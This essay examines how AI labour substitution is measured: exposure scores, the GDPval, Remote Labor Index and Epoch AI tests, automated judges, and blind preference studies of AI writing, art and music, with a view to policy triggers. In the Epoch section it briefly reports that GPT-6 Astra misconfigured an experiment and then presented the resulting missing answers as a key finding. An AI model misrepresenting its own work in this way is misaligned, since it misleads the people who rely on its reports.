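Exposure scores can depend as much on who rates the tasks as on the method. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico had three leading AI models apply the most widely used rubric to identical tasks. One model rated 14 per cent of tasks as exposed and another 51 per cent, according to *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, published by Northwestern, the university of two of the three researchers. Agreement between models was as low as 57 per cent. When Yin and colleagues used the ratings to estimate AI's effect on county employment, one model's ratings showed a statistically significant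 loss of jobs and another's showed a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

Exposure scores can depend on which model assigns them, and repeating the exercise with the same model does not reveal this. Henseke and colleagues ran their scoring five times, and the average probability that a task was not exposed stayed between 0.504 and 0.508. A government could publish figures that looked stable but would change substantially if it switched models.

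The scores may also measure something broader than exposure to AI. Rai finds that Felten's index and Eloundou's GPT-4 ratings largely capture how much of a job is mental work, which economists were already measuring long before chatbots. If that is right, a fall in employment in high-scoring jobs could come from anything that hurts office workers more than manual workers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics classification partly addresses this disagreement by combining three theoretical indexes with records of Claude and Microsoft Copilot use. It sorts occupations into four categories, from low to very high exposure. Combining sources should reduce the influence of any single rater, but it cannot remove errors that the sources share. All five sources treat the tasks in a job as independent, so none accounts for weak links, and the theoretical indexes describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier.

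### Predicting AI use and job losses

Exposure scores predict fairly well who uses AI. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, predicted AI use among the most exposed fifth of UK workers rose from 32 to 48 per cent, while it stayed at about 7 per cent among the least exposed fifth. Henseke and colleagues also found that their index still predicted use after they accounted for older indexes, which added nothing significant.

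The evidence on jobs is much weaker. Henseke and colleagues estimate that UK job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5 per cent lower than they would have been if the earlier relationship between exposure and hiring had continued, a shortfall of about 84,000 postings a month. They compared each occupation in each area with itself before and after ChatGPT's release, and adjusted for changes affecting the local area or the broad occupational group. The relationship was mostly stable before the release, which supports their interpretation. However, the Bank of England was raising interest rates until August 2023. If higher rates hurt software firms more than schools and hospitals, postings for programmers would fall relative to those for other professionals even if AI had no effect.

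Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes an American study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but this began in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Millet think rising interest rates fit the timing better than ChatGPT does. Henseke and colleagues found that the extra pay associated with exposed work shrank by nearly 12 per cent between 2017 and 2023–24, but ChatGPT was available for only a small part of that period.

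Massenkoff and McCrory compared observed exposure with employment projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). For every additional 10 percentage points of coverage, projected growth from 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. Programmers' 75 per cent coverage would therefore correspond to projected growth about 4.5 points lower than in an occupation with no coverage. Theoretical exposure had no such relationship with the projections. Because the projections are forecasts, and BLS had used Felten's and Eloundou's scores to choose which occupations to research for AI effects, the comparison may partly show that two groups of economists had similar expectations.

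Employment figures are mixed. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in 18 occupations that the bureau had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. The 18 include medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers grew quickly, so employment in the other occupations fell by more than 0.2 per cent overall. But McCrory found in his August 2026 update that unemployment had still not risen faster in the occupations whose tasks people most often automate with Claude. He also found that job postings for software engineers had rebounded since May 2025 by more than the average for other jobs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected his conclusion to remain valid for 12 months.

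These findings can all be true, because employers may stop hiring in an occupation without dismissing anyone, and people who fail to get a job in one occupation may find work in another. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found employment changes concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it. An index that ignores this distinction may average occupations where employment is rising with others where it is falling.

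### High scores for workers who gain

An exposure score usually indicates that AI could save a worker time. In experiments that Manning describes, AI cut the time people took on professional writing tasks by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent, and software developers with an AI assistant finished a coding task 55.8 per cent faster. Eloundou's rule would count the coding task as exposed. As with the copy editors, these workers' earnings could rise or fall depending on demand, and the exposure score would be the same either way.

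The official US classification lists both customer service representatives and web developers among its 206 occupations with very high exposure, according to TechInformed. The bureau expects customer service to lose 141,800 jobs by 2035, a fall of 5 per cent, but web development to grow by nearly 4 per cent. It also expects 35 per cent more data scientists, partly because of demand for AI, although *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* gives them an exposure score of about 0.70, among the highest in the paper.

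Low scores can also understate substitution. If a reader spends the evening chatting with an AI character instead of reading a novel, task ratings do not reflect this change, because no one has automated any of the novelist's tasks.

Exposure therefore does not always mean substitution. Substitution is more likely when AI does the task without much help, the task takes up most of the job, and buyers do not want much more of the product when it becomes cheaper. Existing indexes cover the first two conditions to some extent but not the third, which depends on elasticities that economists have trouble estimating.

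### Directing help and imposing duties

In July 2026, California's Employment Development Department launched a tracker that uses exposure scores to follow unemployment claims among more and less exposed workers (California EDD's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*). Claims have risen among exposed workers who are highly educated, or who work in technology or in San Francisco, though the tracker's creators caution that other economic changes could explain this. The scores do not need to be very accurate to identify possible problems, because officials can investigate before they act.

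Giving money to everyone in an occupation with a high exposure score would be wasteful. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) counts 37.1 million highly exposed US workers, of whom 26.5 million are in jobs where people are generally well placed to find other work. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative staff, have limited savings, few local opportunities or other disadvantages. A grant of $1,000 to every highly exposed worker would cost $37.1 billion, with only $6.1 billion going to this vulnerable group. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* suggests that exposure could still be useful as one of several criteria, although it describes the scores as "conjecture" rather than measurement.

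A measure used to impose a duty to pay compensation would need to meet the six standards much more strictly. Exposure scores do best on cost. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga can repeat their whole classification for under $100, so a government could keep it up to date as AI improves. But if three raters can give very different answers, a company facing a large bill would commission its own ratings from a more favourable model, and would have a reasonable case.

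The most serious problem with exposure scores is attribution, because each occupation has one score for the whole country. A publisher that has replaced all its illustrators would have the same score as one that bans AI. A levy based on the score would charge them equally unless officials gathered separate evidence about each company, and the levy would then depend mostly on that evidence. A single national score is also hard for an individual employer to manipulate. Records of AI use are easier to influence, because the AI companies that might owe money decide what to publish.

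The official US categories would be especially unsuitable as a trigger because they rank occupations against one another. If AI became twice as capable in every occupation, the same jobs would remain in the top category. A duty tied to that category would apply from the first day and would never reflect how much AI had changed the economy overall.

A legislature could more sensibly use exposure scores to decide who has to supply information. It might require employers with many staff in high-scoring occupations to report annually on what they have automated and whom they have hired. A wrong score would then mean some unnecessary paperwork for a firm. The law would also have to count freelancers, who don't appear in layoff notices.

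## Blind comparisons of AI and professional work

Exposure scores depend on a rater's opinion of what AI could do. Researchers can instead give an AI system a job that a professional has already finished and have judges compare the two results without knowing which came from AI. The usual headline figure from these blind comparisons is the win-or-tie rate, the share in which judges consider the AI work at least as good as the human work.

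These tests come closer to measuring functional substitutability than exposure scores do, because judges examine finished work, such as a contract or floor plan. But their results vary widely. In 2025, the highest score by an AI system was 47.6 per cent on one major test of professional work and 2.5 per cent on another.

### OpenAI's GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the first of these tests, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each produce more than 5 per cent of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. The 44 include lawyers, nurses, editors, journalists and film editors, but no illustrators or graphic designers.

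Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations. The average task takes an expert seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and human judges grade a subset of 220, five for each occupation.

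A judge from the same occupation reads the request, then ranks two or more unlabelled versions of the work. OpenAI's judges took over an hour per comparison on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three judges grade each result, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the content. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Judges who recognized AI work could have scored it lower or higher depending on their opinion of AI, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

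Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI ran the test, so favouritism is unlikely to explain a win by a competitor's model. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often for not fully following instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently failed to provide promised files. Scores then rose quickly. The *GDPval* poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), shown at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives a rate of roughly 74 per cent for the top model and more than 50 per cent for several others.

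Two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time. If every pair has a right answer and judges make mistakes at random, that rate implies that each judge is right about 82 per cent of the time. A model that deserved to win 20 comparisons out of 100 would then gain about 14 wins by mistake and lose about 4, for a score of about 31. Random mistakes pull every score towards 50, so weak models score too high and strong ones too low. But some of the disagreement is probably a difference in taste, and clients differ in taste too.

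More recent results on the same tasks are less useful for measuring substitution because they compare AI models with each other. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives each model an Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November 2026 with 1,866, while the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has a fixed rating of 1,600. On the usual Elo scale, that 266-point lead means Opus 5.5 would win about 82 per cent of comparisons between the two. A court cannot tell from this whether either model's work would satisfy an editor's client. The ratings would also stay the same if every model improved by the same amount.

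### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the second test, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), from freelance work. They hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each past project the freelancers shared. After screening, and with some additions from elsewhere, the set contained 240 projects, including animation, architecture, graphic design, audio production and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project (mean 28.9), and the median cost was $200 (mean $632.60).

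An AI system gets the brief and the client's files. An evaluator then compares its work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if the evaluator judges that "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned job and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but switched to an overall judgement because a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

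Evaluators in this test know which version is the professional's, unlike in GDPval, where comparisons are blind. Knowing this could make them stricter with AI work, but many real clients also know, or would want to know, who made what they are buying.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GDPval. The higher rate is weak evidence of reliability because the best system at the time passed only 2.5 per cent of projects. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time, since both would fail nearly every project. The agreement rate will be better evidence once AI passes a larger share of projects.

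In the first round, 45.6 per cent of failures involved poor quality, which Scale Labs describes as child-like or amateur work, and 35.7 per cent involved incomplete work such as truncated videos. The few passes were mostly in tasks such as sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports. Freelance logo designers could therefore already have faced serious competition from AI, even though the average pass rate for all projects was 2.5 per cent.

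By July 2026 the best pass rate was 15.8 per cent, for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early press reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1 per cent. US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The 16.1 per cent figure corresponds to 35 passes out of 218, and the 15.8 per cent figure to 38 out of 240.

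Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, compared with 21.3 per cent for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate had doubled about every three months. Hinchcliffe cautions against projecting this forward, and one more doubling would bring the rate to 83 per cent. The past pace is still a problem for a legal trigger, because a regulator who measured once a year would have seen 2.5 per cent one autumn and 41.3 per cent the next.

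CAIS grouped the projects by how long they took a human and found that AI's pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. A law that defined the affected work by its length, on the assumption that AI takes over short jobs first, could therefore cover the wrong jobs. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but still beyond current models, while AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. CAIS notes that longer jobs are harder for AI in some fields, including coding.

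### The margin of error

Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate, but anyone can estimate one. If *p* is the share of projects that pass and *n* is the number of projects, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For Fable 5 in July, *p* is 0.158 and *n* is 240, so the margin is about 4.6 percentage points and the range is about 11 to 20 per cent. The Wilson method, which works better for small counts, gives 12 to 21 per cent, and the table uses it for the leading results. The published percentages all match whole numbers of projects out of 240.

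| System | Date | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | 17–27% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% |

The rise from Manus to Fable 5.2 is much too large to be chance, whereas Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project. If a levy applied to any system with a rate above 15 per cent, Fable 5's measured score would make it subject to the levy, even though its true rate could easily be 13 per cent. Fable 5 would be exempt if the legislature required the whole margin of error to be above the threshold. Narrowing that margin to one percentage point would take about 5,100 projects. At $150 each, CAIS's per-project spending limit for Fable 5, running the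 model could cost about $770,000, excluding evaluators' pay.

The margin of error is less clear for GDPval, because its nine comparisons of the same task are not independent. The margin around 47.6 per cent would be about 2 points if they were independent and nearly 7 if the repeats added no information. The uncertainty is much greater for a single occupation, which has only five tasks. If AI matched or beat the professional on three of the five tasks for editors, the Wilson range would be 23 to 88 per cent, which would be almost useless in a lawsuit brought by editors.

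These margins account only for chance in which tasks were included in the test. They would apply to freelance work in general only if the projects were a random sample of it, but freelancers chose which projects to sell, and CAIS and Scale AI excluded any that needed conversation with a client.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that it could hand the task over to the model.

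Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with an average of 65 per cent. They consider all of these tasks failures, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. These results are compatible. If a task had ten requirements and the AI had a 65 per cent chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts.

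The mistakes were sometimes serious. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on their output so low that 22 per cent of runs gave no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered graph where Epoch's designer made a simple one.

A month later, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

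This is good evidence that current AI cannot replace a researcher at Epoch, but it is weaker evidence about other employers. Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. A model with a 21 per cent chance of passing each task, close to GPT-6 Astra's rate on the Remote Labor Index, would fail all eleven about 8 per cent of the time.

Before October, Epoch had also removed the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. It makes sense for researchers to drop tasks that have become too easy, but this makes the score on the remaining tasks a poor trigger for law or policy. If Epoch dropped every task as soon as AI mastered it, the test would show that AI could do none of the remaining tasks, however many it had mastered, and the best evidence of actual substitution would be in the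 list of deleted tasks.

### Why the rates differ so much

The three tests measure quite different things.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 occupations, seven hours on average | Freelance projects, 28.9 hours on average | Tasks from one research group |
| Comparison | Unlabelled versions, ranked by an expert in the occupation | AI version against a known professional version | AI version against the requirements for staff |
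| Standard | As good as the professional's or better | Acceptable to a reasonable client and at least as good as the professional's | All requirements met |
| Result in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% | None |
| Latest result against human work | About 74% (ICLR 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | No model met the standard (November 2026) |

Much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the choice of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects in 3D modelling, video and architecture, where a system has to operate specialised software and keep several files consistent. The choice of work can also affect how models rank. Fable 5.2 passes nearly twice as many of the freelance projects as Opus 5.5, but scores slightly lower on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval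 (1,830 to 1,866, with overlapping margins of error).

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also use different standards. AI can win in GDPval with work that no client would accept, if the professional's version is worse. The same work would fail in the Remote Labor Index.

GDPval's results depend on how ties are counted. Suppose that, in 100 comparisons, judges prefer the AI version in 30, prefer the human version in 50, and call the other 20 a tie. The win-or-tie rate is 50 per cent, which the ICLR poster treats as parity, even though the AI lost more often than it won. The win rate, which Epoch AI shows by default on its GDPval page, is only 30 per cent. A statute that referred to "the GDPval score" without specifying the rate would invite litigation. Ties do not explain the gap between the two tests, however, because the Remote Labor Index also counts work that merely equals the professional's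 as a success.

GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs to know, whereas a human editor often has to find out what the author and publisher want before starting. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, the models did worse. The Remote Labor Index also supplies a sufficient brief, while Epoch's tasks require the model to find relevant context itself. In February 2026, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch concluded that the tasks in such tests were too self-contained to indicate full automation, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Tests like these could include an illustrator's sixteen hours of drawing but not her four hours of discussions with the editor.

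Finally, scores depend on how much effort and money the testers put into the AI's work. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points when OpenAI told it to check its work more carefully, ran it four times and had a second copy pick the best version. The Remote Labor Index first allowed $30 of computing per project. By July 2026 CAIS allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a second AI system that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. This more generous set-up must account for part of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent. CAIS has not yet measured how much, but it plans to study the effect of spending.

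The fairest set-up for a legal test seems to be the one a typical customer would use. The best possible set-up would show the limit of what AI can do, but few small publishers will pay $150 to have two AI systems debate a cover design.

### Automated judges

Human judging is slow and expensive, so testers have tried using AI instead. OpenAI trained a grading model for GDPval that agrees with human experts 66 per cent of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues still do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

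For the Remote Labor Index, CAIS built a more elaborate judge, an AI agent that opens both versions in the relevant software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. CAIS adjusted the judge's pass mark until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
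|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Like the human evaluators, the automated judge scored both models well above the earlier ones, but its rates were 2.9 and 2.3 times too high. Under a 15 per cent trigger, both companies would have been liable based on the judge's rates, but neither based on the human evaluators' rates.

An automated judge can make an error of this size and still agree with human evaluators on most projects. Human evaluators passed 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and the automated judge passed 43, so it wrongly passed at least 28. If those were its only mistakes, it would have agreed with the humans on 88 per cent of projects. Its mistakes mostly favoured the AI, so they did not cancel out. Anyone who proposes an automated judge for legal purposes should therefore have to report its error in the overall pass rate, including for models released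 after its last calibration.

CAIS thinks the judge fails because judging requires the same skill with professional software that AI workers lack. One project called for a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator can tell that the picture is fake by opening the model and inspecting it, but CAIS says a judge that cannot reliably operate the software won't do this.

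An automated judge may miss a larger share of AI's failures as AI improves, since more of them will look like successes at first glance. Human evaluators could recheck a random sample of the work it passes and correct the total number of passes. That would cost less than judging everything by hand, but relying on a sample would bring back a margin of error.

### What a win leaves out

If judges prefer AI output to a professional's work without knowing which is which, that is strong evidence that the output itself is good enough for the job, at least when the judges can recognize its faults. This is most of the evidence a regulator would need for a levy on systems capable of replacing human work. The tests leave out several things that affect whether buyers switch.

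The first is the cost of checking. Suppose a business report takes an analyst seven hours at $60 an hour, or $420. An AI attempt costs $5, and an expert needs an hour, or $60, to check it. If it fails, the analyst writes the report anyway. Trying AI first saves money only if

chance of success × cost of human work > cost of the attempt + cost of checking

With these figures, the firm would save money only if the chance of success were above about 15 per cent. At 47.6 per cent, it would save about $135 a report. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models in a similar way, allowing the model several attempts before the expert took over, and found potential savings in time and money.

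The same calculation is less favourable for freelance projects. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on all 240 projects, the attempts would have cost $36,000. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, so a pass rate of 15.8 per cent would have saved about $23,000, assuming that the projects it passed were of average value. The 41.3 per cent rate would save about $59,000, more than the attempts would cost on the same budget. Many attempts would cost less than the cap, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a lower price than for the previous versions. A client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had passed.

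Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with "autoflation", which assumes that the client uses AI for the projects where it succeeds and a person for the rest, and so ignores the money spent on failed attempts. Suppose a client has ten projects that would cost $200 each from a freelancer, and an AI that charges $50 an attempt succeeds at two. Autoflation is 15 per cent, because the bill falls from $2,000 to $1,700. But a client who does not know in advance which two will succeed has to try the AI on all ten, and pays $500 for the attempts plus $1,600 for freelancers, a total of $2,100.

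Clients also ask for changes, whereas GDPval's judges see a single finished version and don't request revisions. In the bathroom project, a client who liked GPT-5.5's picture but wanted the basin moved would have found that the 3D model was unusable. For other work, AI might do better than it does in the tests, because a client can ask for twenty revisions without paying a freelancer for each.

A win-or-tie rate also doesn't reflect liability, because it counts every loss equally, whether the problem is a crooked table or a missing clause. Suppose AI drafts a contract at least as well as a lawyer 98 times out of 100, and each of the other two drafts contains an error that costs the client $50,000. The errors cost an average of $1,000 per contract, which could easily exceed the saving on drafting, so the client might well keep the lawyer despite the 98 per cent win-or-tie rate.

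Blinding also hides whether AI produced the work, and a publisher that bans AI would reject AI work for that reason alone. This matters much less for some kinds of work, such as formatting a spreadsheet, where few people mind whether AI was used.

AI can replace human work even when it loses a blind comparison. A publisher might think an illustrator's $1,000 cover is better than the AI version in every respect and still choose the AI version because it costs $20. GDPval would record a loss for AI, and the AI cover would probably also fail in the Remote Labor Index because it does not match the professional's. Both tests could therefore understate how many commissions illustrators lose to cheap AI work that buyers consider good enough.

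## Blind preference tests of writing, art and music

People buy novels, pictures and songs mostly for pleasure, so their own taste decides whether AI work can replace a human's. Researchers have therefore tested ordinary readers, viewers and listeners as well as experts. They usually ask participants which work AI made, which they like better, or which they would pay for. Lost sales depend on the answer to the last question, but most experiments ask one of the first two.

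### Imitations of fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the experiment most relevant to the copyright cases. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 for each passage of up to 450 words imitating an author such as Ernest Hemingway or Han Kang. The writers worked from 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, got the same instructions. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, which produced 150 pairs of passages, one human and one AI.

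Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on chosen material. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and fine-tuned a separate copy on each author's works, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate. Each model wrote one passage, which they paired with all three human versions, giving 90 more pairs.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers from Britain and the US judged the pairs, though the writers never judged their own work. Nobody told them which passages came from AI. In some comparisons they chose the better-written passage. In others they saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it. The table gives each group's odds ratio (above 1 favours AI) and the share of comparisons that AI won.

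| Judges | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Expert writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. If *p* is the share of comparisons that AI wins, its odds of winning are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) and the human's odds are the reverse, so dividing one by the other gives

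odds ratio = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

At 70 per cent, AI's odds are 2.33 and the odds ratio is about 5.4. Readers chose AI a little over twice as often as the human writing, so it would be wrong to tell a court that they preferred it by five to one. The percentages for fine-tuned AI are the paper's own estimates, and those for prompted AI are calculated from the formula.

The difference between the two AI columns matters most for copyright, because the prompted models are a rough control group. Training on one author's books raised AI's share of the expert votes on quality from 27 to 58 per cent, which suggests that the copying made the output more competitive. The comparison is inexact because the prompted passages covered more authors and came from three models. GPT-4o had probably already trained on some of the same books, in which case the difference understates the effect of copying.

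The fine-tuned result is based on only 30 AI passages, but AI was ahead on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the fine-tuned passages, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So even when readers prefer AI on average, many may still prefer the human version.

Fine-tuning also made AI text much harder for software to detect. The detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models and 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models. A regulator who used a detector to count AI novels could miss most of those written by fine-tuned models.

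Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost a median of $81 per author, compared with roughly $25,000 for one of the human writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that the $81 excludes the work of turning raw text into a publishable book. If an editor spent 200 hours on that work at $50 an hour, the total would be about $10,100 and the saving would be 60 per cent, rather than the 99.7 per cent in the paper.

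*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to report the same experiment, with the same ethics approval number, 28 writers and 240 pairs, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It uses 131 general readers and decides each pair by majority vote. Experts favoured the human passage in 82.7 per cent of pairs with prompted AI, but the AI passage in 62.2 per cent of pairs with fine-tuned AI. Majority voting widens the margins, as prompted AI won 27 per cent of individual expert votes on quality but only 17 per cent of the majority verdicts.

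The 2026 paper is more useful on why people chose as they did. General readers tended to reward writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Experts wrote more about narrative voice and imagery. But when Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which passages were AI's, one admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability", and another was "pretty horrified".

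Chakrabarty and Dhillon did not include the real authors' writing in the comparison because judges could have recognised the passages or found them online. AI therefore beat other imitators of Margaret Atwood but was not tested against Atwood's own writing.

The New York Times later ran an online quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI text. With a sample this large, chance could account for only about a third of a percentage point, but the readers chose to take part and may not resemble book buyers. FlowingData (2026), a data visualisation site, objects that isolated short passages do not need sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers.

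### Poems, pictures and songs

Blind tests in other media have produced similar results, often with many more participants than works. In a poetry experiment by Porter and Machery, 230 people rated ten poems, five of them by AI, and then guessed who had written each. They rated the AI poems higher. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which reanalysed the data, reports that they also judged AI poems to be human work more often than poems by famous poets.

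Chen and colleagues also studied a test that a blogger posted in 2024, in which 11,123 people tried to identify the AI images among 50 pictures. The median participant got 60 per cent right, somewhat better than guessing. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-generated. The participants were readers of one blog. People who make AI art had submitted the AI images, so the test probably compared good AI pictures with good human ones, and it is weaker evidence about the average generated image.

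In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) paired songs that users of the AI music generator Suno had shared online with songs by independent artists. They screened out inattentive participants and anyone who knew the songs, leaving 308 people and 1,232 answers. Listeners who picked one song as AI-generated were right 53 per cent of the time when the songs were paired at random, no better than chance, and 66 per cent when the paired songs were similar. A litigant could therefore make AI music look easier or harder to recognise by choosing the pairs.

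Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. Listeners picked one song as the AI's in only 57 per cent of answers. In the rest, they said that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. The headline accuracy of 60 per cent for all pairs excludes those answers. If they count as failures, listeners were right about a third of the time.

This helps explain the most widely reported music result. The streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97 per cent of 9,000 adults in eight countries failed to tell AI music from human music in a survey by the polling company Ipsos. Participants heard three tracks. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), two were AI rock songs and the third came from a 1970 album by the band Juicy Lucy.

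Deezer did not say in its announcement what counted as failure. If people had to classify all three tracks correctly, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − ½ × ½ × ½). The reported failure rate of 97 per cent is 9.5 points higher, which suggests that these tracks misled people, perhaps because an old recording sounds odd to modern ears. The survey's 9,000 listeners make it good evidence about these three tracks, but three tracks are too few to tell us much about AI music in general.

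### Telling, liking and paying

People can fail to identify AI work and still prefer the human version. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 avid readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent novels with translations produced by AI agents. Each reader took two books and read about 8,000 words of both versions. They correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 cases, close to chance. But they preferred the human translation for 522 of 772 short passages compared side by side, a statistically significant result. In the blog test, by contrast, people identified AI pictures slightly better than chance but liked some of them most.

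People also tend to think that a human made the work they prefer. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, Ferstler's readers thought the translation they preferred was the human one. In the picture test, 76.6 per cent of people believed that a human had made their favourite, while 54.6 per cent of other participants believed this of the same pictures. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether liking a work leads people to think a human made it or thinking so leads them to like it, and both may happen.

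Neither question reveals what people would spend. Economists can measure this with a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, which *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) uses for AI-generated text. A participant names the most she would pay, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is below her bid, she buys at that price, and otherwise she gets nothing. Someone who values a text at $6 has no reason to bid $10, because she might then have to pay $8. Participants have this incentive to bid honestly only if they pay real money, and *Artificial Aesthetics* describes its bids as hypothetical or only weakly tied to payment.

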